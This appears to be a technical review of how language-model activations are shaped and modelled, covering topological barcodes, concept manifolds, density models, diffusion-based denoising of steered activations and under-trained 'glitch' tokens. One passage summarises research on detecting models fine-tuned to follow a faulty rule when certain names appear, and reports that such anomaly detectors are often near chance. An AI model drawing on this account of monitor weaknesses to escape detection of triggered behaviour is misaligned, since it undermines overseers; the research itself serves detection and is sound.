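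Much of this difference may reflect the distances between points more than their topology. The average death of the pieces separated the two conditions best, and it equals the average edge length in the shortest network that connects all the points. Doubling every distance would double this average without creating or removing a hole. The number of loops doesn't change under such scaling, but Fay and colleagues do not try to interpret individual loops.

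A classifier that used the barcodes separated the two conditions perfectly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it classified whole subsamples, which overlap heavily. The 64 subsamples per condition contain 262,144 draws from a data set of about 62,000 inputs. In Mistral 7B, a simple linear method also classified single activations with at least 99.5 per cent accuracy at all five layers reported.

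In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) tracked how barcodes changed during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on conversations chosen for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At each checkpoint, they recorded last-token activations for the same 750 prompts (250 helpful, 250 harmful and 250 benign). They again computed barcodes in degrees 0 and 1, on 64 subsamples per condition.

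The loops changed most during the early steps and then changed less. In Gemma 3 1B, the change peaked near step 20. Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the checkpoints to check that this timing was not an accident. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, more of the change occurred in the first third of training than expected from the shuffled orders. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, also showed the early burst but soon returned to their starting level, while the loops kept changing.

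They also compared the activations with random Gaussian clouds of the same size and dimension. They concluded that the useful signal was in how all the summary statistics changed together, not in any single one. A Gaussian cloud has no holes, but a sample from it usually has many short-lived loops, so loops among activations are not by themselves evidence of holes in the natural region.

Other studies apply the tool to different points. *TIPS* (2026) projects the activations of one question's tokens into fewer dimensions and uses the results as the cloud, so its loops describe how that question's tokens are arranged. In a second analysis, Fay and colleagues plot each component of an activation at one layer against the same component at another. Each point is a neuron, so those loops are not holes in activation space either.

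### What these barcodes can miss

A sample of 4,096 points is very sparse even if the intrinsic dimension is low. In a ten-dimensional cube, that many evenly distributed points would typically be about 0.4 of the cube's width from their nearest neighbours. Holes much smaller than this would be indistinguishable from the ordinary gaps between points. Reducing the gaps tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as many points. Repeated subsampling shows how much a statistic varies between subsamples, but doesn't reveal smaller holes.

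Restricting the analysis to pieces and loops excludes other kinds of holes. A hollow sphere, for example, has a cavity but no lasting loop, because any loop on it can shrink to a point. A thin spherical shell in 4,096 dimensions has a hole of degree 4,095. If natural activations lay in such a shell, as high-dimensional Gaussian vectors do, barcodes in degrees 0 and 1 would miss the empty middle. The computation needed grows quickly with degree. There are about 10¹⁰ possible triangles and 10¹³ tetrahedra among 4,096 points, although good software avoids listing them all.

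The result also depends on the distance measure. Two activations with the same direction and lengths of 50 and 100 are 50 apart in Euclidean distance, but layer normalization makes them nearly identical before the next layer processes them, so a hole between them may matter little for that layer's computation. Schulte and Rügamer also found that activations get longer through the layers, so a loop that dies at a distance of 20 may be large relative to the activations at one layer and small at another. Persistent homology measures shape rather than probability, so estimating how common activations are on either side of a gap requires a density model.

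### Curves and loops for single concepts

Researchers have had more success with small parts of the natural region. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses prompts from a fixed template in which only one concept varies, and plots the activations along the few directions in which they vary most. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week form a cycle, and those for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. The activations for temperatures also vary smoothly. The paper cites work by Engels and colleagues on days of the week, by Modell and colleagues on other periodic concepts, and by Gurnee and colleagues on open-ended numbers, which lie along a line.

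Any seven points can be connected into a loop, so the evidence that the days form a cycle is their order. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, so a random arrangement would match calendar order with probability 1 in 360. Choosing among many layers and projections would make a chance match more likely. Stronger evidence is that moving activations between the averages for neighbouring values changed the model's answers smoothly. Still, the paper calls the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope, and leaves open whether real activations satisfy the mathematical definition.

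Templates find only the curves that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders might find others. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a few active features out of a large learned set. It could represent the cycle of days with a small group of features that are active for every day but whose strengths vary from day to day. Or it could use separate features for different parts of the cycle, such as one for Monday and Tuesday and another for midweek.

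In artificial data with known manifolds in 128 dimensions, a small shared group of features worked best when about four features were active at a time. When too many were active, each point activated redundant features. The autoencoders for real activations produced a mixture of these two solutions, which the paper calls dilution. Dilution makes a curve hard to recognize from any single feature. Grouping features by how often they were active together recovered known curves and suggested new ones, but the paper warns that features that respond to several things make this method unreliable.

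Even a complete list of curves would not determine the shape of the whole region. The same paper proposes a model in which an activation is a sum of points from several concept manifolds, with only a few concepts present at once, though it doesn't claim that real networks satisfy this model. Suppose days and months each form a circle, in separate planes. If each text mentions a day or a month but never both, the activations form two separate circles. If every text mentions both, the sums form a torus, the surface of a ring, which is a single piece and encloses a cavity.

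A template that varies only the day produces one circle in either case. To distinguish the cases, researchers would have to vary both concepts together and look for the cavity, which requires computing homology of degree 2. A hundred concepts give 4,950 pairs to test.

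## Statistical models of where activations lie

Researchers can draw a boundary around natural activations by fitting a probability distribution to a sample of them. The fitted model gives every vector a density, which is a probability per unit of volume. Researchers then treat a vector as off-manifold if its density is below a chosen threshold, such as the density that 99 per cent of natural activations exceed. The boundary's position depends on the data and on the shapes the model can represent.

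### One ellipsoid

The simplest model is a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, and the Mahalanobis distance tells us which ellipsoid a vector x lies on:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the data's standard deviation along it. Suppose two components of an activation both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In ordinary distance, the point (2, 2) is twice as far from the mean as (1, −1). But the data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal through (2, 2) and only 0.1 along the diagonal through (1, −1), so the Mahalanobis distances are √(8/1.9) ≈ 2.05 and √(2/0.1) ≈ 4.47. By this measure, about 12 per cent of the data lie farther from the mean than (2, 2), and about one point in 22,000 lies farther than (1, −1), although neither component of (1,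 −1) is unusual by itself.

The logarithm of a Gaussian's density is −d²/2 plus a constant, where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean, so a threshold on distance is also a threshold on density. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, used this density to detect odd sentences from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three older transformers with 768-dimensional activations. At each layer, they fitted a single Gaussian to the activations of all the tokens in 1,000 ordinary English sentences. They then took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and scored each sentence by adding up the negative log densities of its tokens' activations. In RoBERTa's best layer, the ungrammatical sentence scored higher in 83 per cent of pairs.

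A high score can also mean that a word is rare. Li and colleagues found that in the lower layers, activations for frequent tokens lay near the centre of the Gaussian and those for rare tokens lay at its edge, an effect that weakened towards the output. Errors in verb endings raised the scores at earlier layers than mismatches of meaning did. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, didn't raise them at any intermediate layer, so a sentence can be strange without producing activations that are improbable under this model.

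One ellipsoid also covers places where no activations lie. If the activations for a cyclic concept form a loop, the fitted Gaussian has its highest density in the empty middle. *Rainproof* (2022) shows a similar failure in translation models, whose activations form several clusters while the Mahalanobis distance assumes one. This is easy to fix for classifiers by measuring the distance to the nearest class instead of to the overall mean, as *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes. A model that generates text has no classes, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) compares the distance to the first Gaussian with the distance to a second one, fitted to broader background data.

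In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned names like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned names like Bob. They fitted detectors to activations from easy Alice-type prompts, then tested them on harder prompts of both types. They measured the probability that a random Bob-type prompt scores as more unusual than a random Alice-type one, which would be 0.5 by chance. One detector, which could also use unlabelled test prompts, averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. On several of the Llama tasks, however, the detectors did little better than chance.

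No detector worked for every model and task, and tasks that were easy for one kind of detector were usually easy for the others. These results show that distance from a sample of activations is an unreliable sign that a model has changed its behaviour. They don't show that the detectors misplace the edge of the natural region, because both types of prompt were ordinary text on which the models had been fine-tuned.

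### Thousands of flattened ellipsoids

A more flexible model covers the space with many Gaussians. In 4,096 dimensions, however, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to fit for each of thousands of regions. A mixture of factor analyzers reduces this number by letting each region extend mainly in a few directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this method to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with ten directions per region. An activation x in region k is

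x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where μ_k is the region's centre, the ten columns of W_k are its main directions, z is a vector of ten independent Gaussian numbers, and ε is noise that varies independently in each component. The noise has a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ, which all regions share. The density of the whole mixture is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ),

where πₖ is the share of activations that the model assigns to region k and N is the Gaussian density. In Llama, each region needs only about 45,000 numbers.

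Shafran and colleagues chose the initial centres by running K-means on 4 million activations. K-means repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. They then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to raise the density that the statistical model assigned to 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection. They did this for two layers of each language model, with roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions.

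They had a language model label a sample of the regions, based on the texts whose activations had the highest density in each. Narrow regions concentrated on one token or a similarly specific pattern. One Llama region, for example, contained almost only the token "National", and its main directions separated uses such as sports leagues, historic registers and government committees. Broad regions covered a theme, such as film genres or emotions. As the number of regions increased, a larger share of them was narrow in both models. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, whereas most of Llama's were still broad with 32,000 regions.

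Neighbouring regions often had related contents. Of the 670 regions Shafran and colleagues examined, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest regions. This fits the nearest-neighbour results in the previous section, where activations were grouped into clouds by word, and it also shows that a theme can extend over several clouds.

The evidence that the regions are flat is weaker. Shafran and colleagues rebuilt activations from a region's centre and its ten directions, and compared the squared error with the error from using only the nearest K-means centre. The error from the centre alone was 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so the ten directions removed only about a quarter to a third of it. That is far more than ten random directions would remove, but most of the variation around a centre remains as noise. They also write that sparse autoencoders had lower errors in every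 setting, but their own figures contradict this. At layer 8 of Llama, the mixture's error was 0.004 to 0.005, and the autoencoder's was 0.023.

A mixture's region assignments can also be misleading on their own. The region probabilities always add up to one, so even a vector far from all the data may get a confident assignment. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that activations unlike the training sample can end up in a region that fits them badly. The total density p(x) or the reconstruction error is a better basis for drawing a boundary, though they didn't test how well either separates natural from unnatural activations.

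### Learning the distribution by removing noise

A diffusion model learns where data lie by learning to turn noise into data, and it doesn't require the regions to be ellipsoids. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such models on one billion activations from the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and again for Llama 3.1 8B. They took the activations from web documents, at every token except the special one that opens each document.

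During training, they mix each activation z₀ with a random Gaussian vector ε:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + tε,

so that t = 0 gives the original activation and t = 1 gives pure noise. A neural network receives z_t and t, and learns to predict the velocity u = ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Suppose one component of z₀ is 2 and the same component of ε is −1. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. Going backwards by half a unit of t adds 1.5 and recovers the 2.

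The network can't know the velocity exactly, because many pairs of activation and noise produce the same mixture. It minimizes its squared error by predicting the average velocity over all these pairs, which points directly away from the average of the natural activations that could be behind z_t. A step in the opposite direction therefore leads towards that average. To generate a new activation, Luo and colleagues start with pure noise and take many small steps backwards, with a new prediction at each one:

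z_t′ = z_t + û · (t′ − t), with t′ < t,

where û is the predicted velocity.

The same procedure can pull an altered activation towards the natural region. Luo and colleagues add a steering vector to an activation, mix the result half and half with noise, and then remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides small details, including small departures from the natural region, and the network replaces them with details typical of natural activations. A large shift partly survives the noise, so the result can keep the intended change in meaning. Starting with more noise corrects more but also erases more of the original.

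Luo and colleagues call this projection onto the manifold. In geometry, projection usually means finding the nearest point on a set. Their procedure is random and isn't guaranteed to find the nearest point, so the distance it moves an activation doesn't measure how far off-manifold the activation was.

### How natural the samples are

Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. Their main evidence is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors:

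F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They used 50,000 activations on each side. Two finite samples of real activations also differ slightly, which sets a floor. For comparison, they measured activations that a sparse autoencoder had rebuilt from real ones.

| Set compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
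| Samples from the largest diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

In the 1B model, the diffusion samples were 0.31 above the floor and the autoencoder's reconstructions were 1.77 above it, even though the autoencoder had the advantage of starting from real activations. In the 8B model, the samples were 3.33 above the floor and the reconstructions 4.31, so the diffusion model's gap was only about 23% smaller.

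Even a Fréchet distance at the floor would not show that the samples are realistic, because it compares only means and covariances. For example, a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1. A standard Gaussian has the same mean and variance, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, although the Gaussian almost never produces either number. Similarly, the single Gaussian from the start of this section would score close to the floor on any set of activations, because it is fitted by copying their mean and covariance. The Fréchet distance therefore can't show whether the diffusion model has learned any structure beyond one ellipsoid, such as clusters, curves or holes.

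The other evidence for the claim is a plot of real and generated activations along their two directions of greatest variation. With 20 or more steps of noise removal, the two sets of points looked alike for the 8B model. But the autoencoder's reconstructions also looked like real activations in this kind of plot, despite their larger Fréchet distance. A stricter test would be to train a classifier to separate real from generated activations using all 4,096 components.

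The language model's response is better evidence. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations of Llama 3.1 8B half and half with noise, removed the noise with their diffusion model, and put the results back into Llama at all ordinary positions. This raised Llama's average loss on new web text by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 5 and 22 per cent. The diffusion model's advantage carried over to the chat version of Llama, where the losses rose by 0.086 and 0.222. However, these activations still contained half of the original signal, so we can't tell from this test how the language model would respond to samples generated from pure noise.

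### What more computation buys

For the 1B model, Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest had about three times as many parameters as the language model it described. The training loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Halving the distance to it takes about 60 times as much computation, because 60^(−0.169) is about one half. The largest model used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76. Another halving, to 0.64, would need about 10²¹. Steering results improved along with the loss, but a lower average loss doesn't guarantee a better boundary, since rare activations contribute little to the average.

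The steering results are the most practical evidence that the diffusion model captures something about natural activations. A strong steering vector often makes text repetitive or incoherent. In one example, a vector meant to produce terms about scientific testing made Llama repeat a few words about determining a method. After noise was added to the steered activations and the diffusion model denoised them, Llama wrote a grammatical sentence about official testing methods.

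Luo and colleagues tested this more systematically with 500 autoencoder features, three persona vectors and vectors for positive or negative sentiment. They varied the steering strength and had a language model score each text for fluency and how well it expressed the concept. For one sentiment test, they instead used a classifier and the model's own loss. With denoising, the text expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. They needed to compare both measures because denoising might improve fluency by undoing part of the steering. The gains were largest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

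Denoising improved on steering alone, but some of the text was still poor. For the "evil" persona, the published examples compare outputs with and without denoising at a fluency of 34 out of 100. The results also don't show that steering needs such a detailed model of the activations. One could test this by denoising with a single Gaussian, for which the best prediction has a simple formula, and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

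Luo and colleagues model each token position separately, so every activation in a sentence could look natural by itself even if the combination never occurs in real text. This can happen when activation patching mixes vectors from different runs. Most of their models cover only one layer. A version trained on all 16 layers of the 1B model had a Fréchet distance of 0.66 at the middle layer, compared with 0.55 for a model trained only on that layer. *UniSteer* (2026) extends the approach with a flow-matching model that also takes a written description of the desired behaviour as input.

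### When foreign data look likely

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but they leave this for future work. Experiments with images give a reason for caution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow, a network that computes an exact density by mapping data to a Gaussian through invertible steps. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

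Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 images gave a higher density to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, the new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, or a density 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for a typical house number. Two other kinds of density model also gave the house numbers the higher density, but a flow trained on house numbers did not give a higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

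One explanation, which *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) discusses, is that the foreign images have a similar mean to the training data but vary less, so they sit inside the training distribution. The same can happen with a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, where nearly all samples lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 64 from the mean. Moving a sample halfway towards the mean reduces this distance to 32 and raises the log density by 1,536, so a threshold that rejects only low densities would accept the resulting vector. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, describes this as a problem of typicality, in which a foreign point scores higher than ordinary samples because it is nearer the peak of the density. For a Gaussian, also rejecting points that are too close to the mean solves the problem.

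Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found the same behaviour in diffusion models and proposed another explanation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, so a very thin region can have a high density and almost no probability. For example, a model in three dimensions might have two clusters. The natural cluster is a sheet with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The foreign cluster is a thread with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. Even if the model gives the thread a probability of only one in a thousand, the density at the thread's centre is about ten times that at the sheet's centre, because the thread is 10,000 times thinner than the sheet in one direction.

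This explains how a model can assign high likelihood to foreign data yet almost never generate them, and why the foreign data in these failures are usually simpler than the training data, a pattern that *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes. Kamkari and colleagues accept a point as natural only if the model's distribution has both high density and high local intrinsic dimension there. On image benchmarks, this test matched or beat other methods that used the same kinds of model.

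The explanation may apply to language models. Cheng and colleagues estimated a lower dimension for activations from shuffled text than for those from normal text, and this is where Kamkari and colleagues expect density to fail. A good density model of natural activations might therefore assign high density to activations from some gibberish. But part of the problem with images may come from networks that focus on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which activations don't have. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) also attributes the high densities to simple features that foreign and training images share, and it improves detection of foreign images with a score that requires complex features to match too.

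Despite these remedies, *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the problem as open. It adds that few researchers have studied the problem in continuous normalizing flows, which include flow-matching models like that of Luo and colleagues.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that the difficulty would remain even if the density were exactly right, because density depends on the coordinates. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, and no value is less likely than another. If the same points are described by y = x², their density becomes 1/(2√y), which is 5 at y = 0.01 and 0.5 at y = 1. Treating densities below 1 as improbable would then mark every point with y above 0.25.

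Shifting and rescaling each component by fixed amounts, as Luo and colleagues do before training, doesn't change which of two activations has the higher density. Layer normalization can change this ordering, because it rescales each vector by a different amount. Perfect density models of the residual stream and of the normalized vectors that the next layer reads could therefore classify different activations as off-manifold.

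## Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever occur in its training text, so training did little to shape their vectors. Anyone can still type one into a prompt, often as a single odd string in an ordinary sentence, and see how the model handles an unfamiliar vector without modifying the model. A glitch token is one that the model fails to repeat, spell or otherwise handle, often because it was so rare in training.

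### How a vocabulary comes to contain them

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, using a smaller collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text therefore gets its own token, even if it is rare in the text the model later trains on.

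GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for " davidjl", with a leading space. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that it comes from the Reddit user davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found other tokens that looked like pieces of game logs and online shopping software. They suspect that OpenAI selected the training text more carefully than the text used to build the vocabulary, and left such sources out.

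A single file can be enough to create a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for code, using the tokenizer's published training data. Some long ones came from one document about the maximum length of variable names in Java, which contained Latin filler text with its words run together.

BPE also keeps the shorter tokens that it merges into longer ones. For example, it had to build " TheNitrome" before it could build " TheNitromeFan", and both stay in the vocabulary. The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever it can, so the shorter one appears only when "Fan" doesn't follow. Such fragments can be rare even if the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text.

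### What training does to the vector of an unseen token

The effect depends on whether the model has one table of token vectors or two. Every model needs a vector for each token at the input, and one at the output to compute the token's score. Many models keep separate tables. If a token never occurs in training, no prediction depends on its input vector, so the log loss gives no reason to change it. Only weight decay does, a common rule that shrinks parameters slightly at every step:

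e ← (1 − ηλ) e,

where e is the token's input vector, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, 100,000 steps shrink the vector to about 5 per cent of its initial length. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting value.

GPT-2 uses the same table at both ends. If h is the vector at the end of the network, token j gets the score e_j · h, and each training step lowers the scores of all tokens except the correct one. For a wrong token with probability p_j, plain gradient descent changes its vector through this score by

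e_j ← e_j − η p_j h.

An unseen token is never the correct next token, so every training step pushes its vector away from the model's final hidden state, h. All unseen tokens get similar pushes, so their vectors end up sharing a direction that gives them very low scores in almost every context. In GPT-2, training shapes these vectors only to make the tokens less likely to be predicted. It never adjusts how the model responds when they appear in its input.

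In Llama models, which add no position vector to the input, the first normalization step enlarges a very short input vector, so the first layer receives whatever direction is left rather than a blank. If the vector is so short that the normalization constant ε dominates, the layer receives almost nothing. In both cases, the layer gets little information about which string the user typed.

### The discovery in 2023

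Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens while searching for prompts that make GPT models produce a chosen word. Their method optimized input vectors while keeping them close to real token embeddings. To see whether neighbouring embeddings have related meanings, they grouped the embeddings with K-means and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. Repeated runs returned the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most of these were the closest token to a cluster's centre but belonged to a different cluster.

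The strings were among the tokens closest to the mean of the embedding table. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the mean, while the average token is 1.00 away.

Their position near the mean embedding can explain why these tokens kept appearing close to cluster centres. Suppose every ordinary embedding is at distance 1 from the mean, and the members of a cluster differ from the mean by a shared component of length c plus an independent remainder. The remainders average out, so the cluster's centre is c from the mean and √(1 − c²) from each member. If c is below 0.71, a token at the mean is closer to the centre than the cluster's members are.

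However, closeness to the mean does not define glitch tokens. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that anomalous tokens also tend to be close to the mean in the smallest GPT-2, but as far from it as possible in the largest. They suggest that these tokens' embeddings may have stayed near their starting values, which could differ between models.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tried twelve ways of asking GPT-3 to repeat the strings, using a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0, so that the software would always pick the most probable next token. The model often replied that it had not heard, or gave a different word. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other replies spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. Some replies changed between identical requests, which Rumbelow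 and Watkins attribute to rounding errors that change which of several almost equally probable tokens ranks highest.

They also tested all 50,257 tokens. After a second round with ChatGPT, there were 374 tokens left that the models didn't repeat properly. They considered about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group is mostly word fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty".

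The strangest replies are easy to overinterpret. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a reader reported telling GPT-3 that a list of glitch tokens was a coded language and asking for a sentence in it. The model wrote one about a powerful being that distributes its code across the universe. The same prompt without the tokens produced a reply about a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose, so the theme had come from the question.

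Some of the odd replies are nevertheless specific to a model. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that these replies correlate between a base model and its instruction-tuned versions. Later tuning may leave a response largely unchanged if training never corrects it.

### Finding them from the weights

Land and Bartolo developed a way to find these tokens without prompting the model with every token. They first set aside tokens that no text can produce and tokens that contain only part of a character, then rank the rest by how untrained their vectors look. For models with separate input and output tables, they use the length of the input vector, since weight decay shrinks the vectors of unseen tokens.

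For models with a single table, they take a set R of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as numbered placeholders, and average their vectors:

u = (1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} e_i.

The score of token j is its cosine distance from this average,

1 − e_j · u / (‖e_j‖ ‖u‖),

and a low score suggests that the token is under-trained. This uses the direction that unseen tokens share, wherever it points in a given model, so the method doesn't depend on their distance from the mean.

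In some models, all embeddings share a large component, which could make every token look similar to u, so Land and Bartolo also tried subtracting the mean embedding or removing the direction of greatest variation before computing the distances. Neither gave consistently better results, and they kept the simpler score. In Gemma 2B, subtracting the mean raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the direction of greatest variation lowered it to 2,889. In GPT-2 Medium, all three versions found 49.

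Finally, they prompt the model with the 2 per cent of tokens that look least trained. They use three repetitive prompts that make the token the obvious continuation, for example by showing many identical inputs and outputs. If the model always gives the token a probability below 1 per cent, they count the token as confirmed under-trained.

OLMo v1.7 has public training data, so the method could be checked against it. The scores closely followed how often each token occurs in training, over the whole range of frequencies and not only for the rarest tokens. Prompting with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were in the 2 per cent that the method would have tested.

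The table shows some of their counts (for OLMo, the figure differs slightly from 175 because their main table gives 178).

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 0.35% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 | 0.31% |
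| Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |

The first four rows are good evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's causes much of the problem. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same collection, The Pile, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has 18 times as many failed tokens. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary and has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

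The vocabulary is only part of the explanation. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens. Longer training or a better ability to copy could each explain the difference.

The prompts test whether a model can produce a token, not whether it can read one. In AI21's Jamba model, the special token that opens a text never reached a probability above about 10⁻⁸, although its vector had clearly been trained. The token occurs only as an input, so the model never had to predict it.

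The weights of commercial models are mostly secret, so Land and Bartolo tested these models by asking them to copy suspicious strings in a piece of Python code. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to copy many strings from their shared vocabulary. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with its own glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Strings that caused errors in Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

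Tang, Qi and colleagues write in *GlitchPatch* (2026) that the problem persists in current models. They cite an essay for GPT-5, a post about odd text from Claude Opus 5, and a bug report in which GPT-6 repeated tokens endlessly. These are isolated reports, and a repetition loop alone doesn't show that a token is under-trained.

### How many tokens count as glitches

Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. They asked each model to repeat the token's string, spell it character by character, and count its characters, and they called the token a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. Glitches made up between 11.86 and 19.50 per cent of each model's vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest share, with 29,451 glitch tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026 (17.17 per cent).

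For Llama, this is about 40 times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the previous version. The definition of a glitch token probably explains most of the gap. A model's failure to count the letters of a string doesn't show that the token is untrained, because a model can use a word correctly without being able to count its letters. For about a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens and a fifth of Qwen's, the model failed only the counting task.

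Tang and colleagues reply that models pass the counting task for at least 80 per cent of the tokens in each vocabulary, so failures depend on the token and aren't just a general weakness at counting. But the failures could depend on how long or unusual the string is, rather than on how often the token appeared in training. Comparing strings of the same length whose tokens differ in training frequency would separate these explanations.

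Without the counting and spelling tasks, Llama still has 11,733 glitch tokens, or 9 per cent of its vocabulary. This count depends on the scoring. The model gets one request and must return exactly the same bytes, so completing "ignty" to "sovereignty" counts as a failure. By contrast, Land and Bartolo's prompts contain many copies of the token, and a probability of 1 per cent is enough to pass. They also mention that models often drop a leading space even from normal tokens.

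Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but 28 per cent fewer glitch tokens. If each token appeared about equally often in both models' training data, the number of glitch tokens depends at least partly on how capable the model is. The larger figures therefore seem to measure the share of tokens that a model handles unreliably in isolation. The share that hardly appeared in training is probably closer to Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1 per cent.

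### The same text with different vectors

Glitch tokens usually stand for strange strings, so a model that fails on one may lack knowledge of the string, or it may know enough about the string but receive a poor vector for the token. Splitting the token can distinguish these causes. "rawdownload" is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, but "raw" and "download" are also tokens, and together they give the model the same text through different vectors. If the model succeeds with the split version, a lack of knowledge about the string can't have caused the failure.

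An early case came up by chance in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. A reader put "rawdownload" in quotation marks and ChatGPT repeated it as "LL". Without the quotation marks, it repeated the string correctly. The word then came directly after a space, so the tokenizer split it into " raw" and "download". Quotation marks might also affect the answer in other ways, but according to a reply on behalf of the post, the tokenization explanation held for large numbers of prompts.

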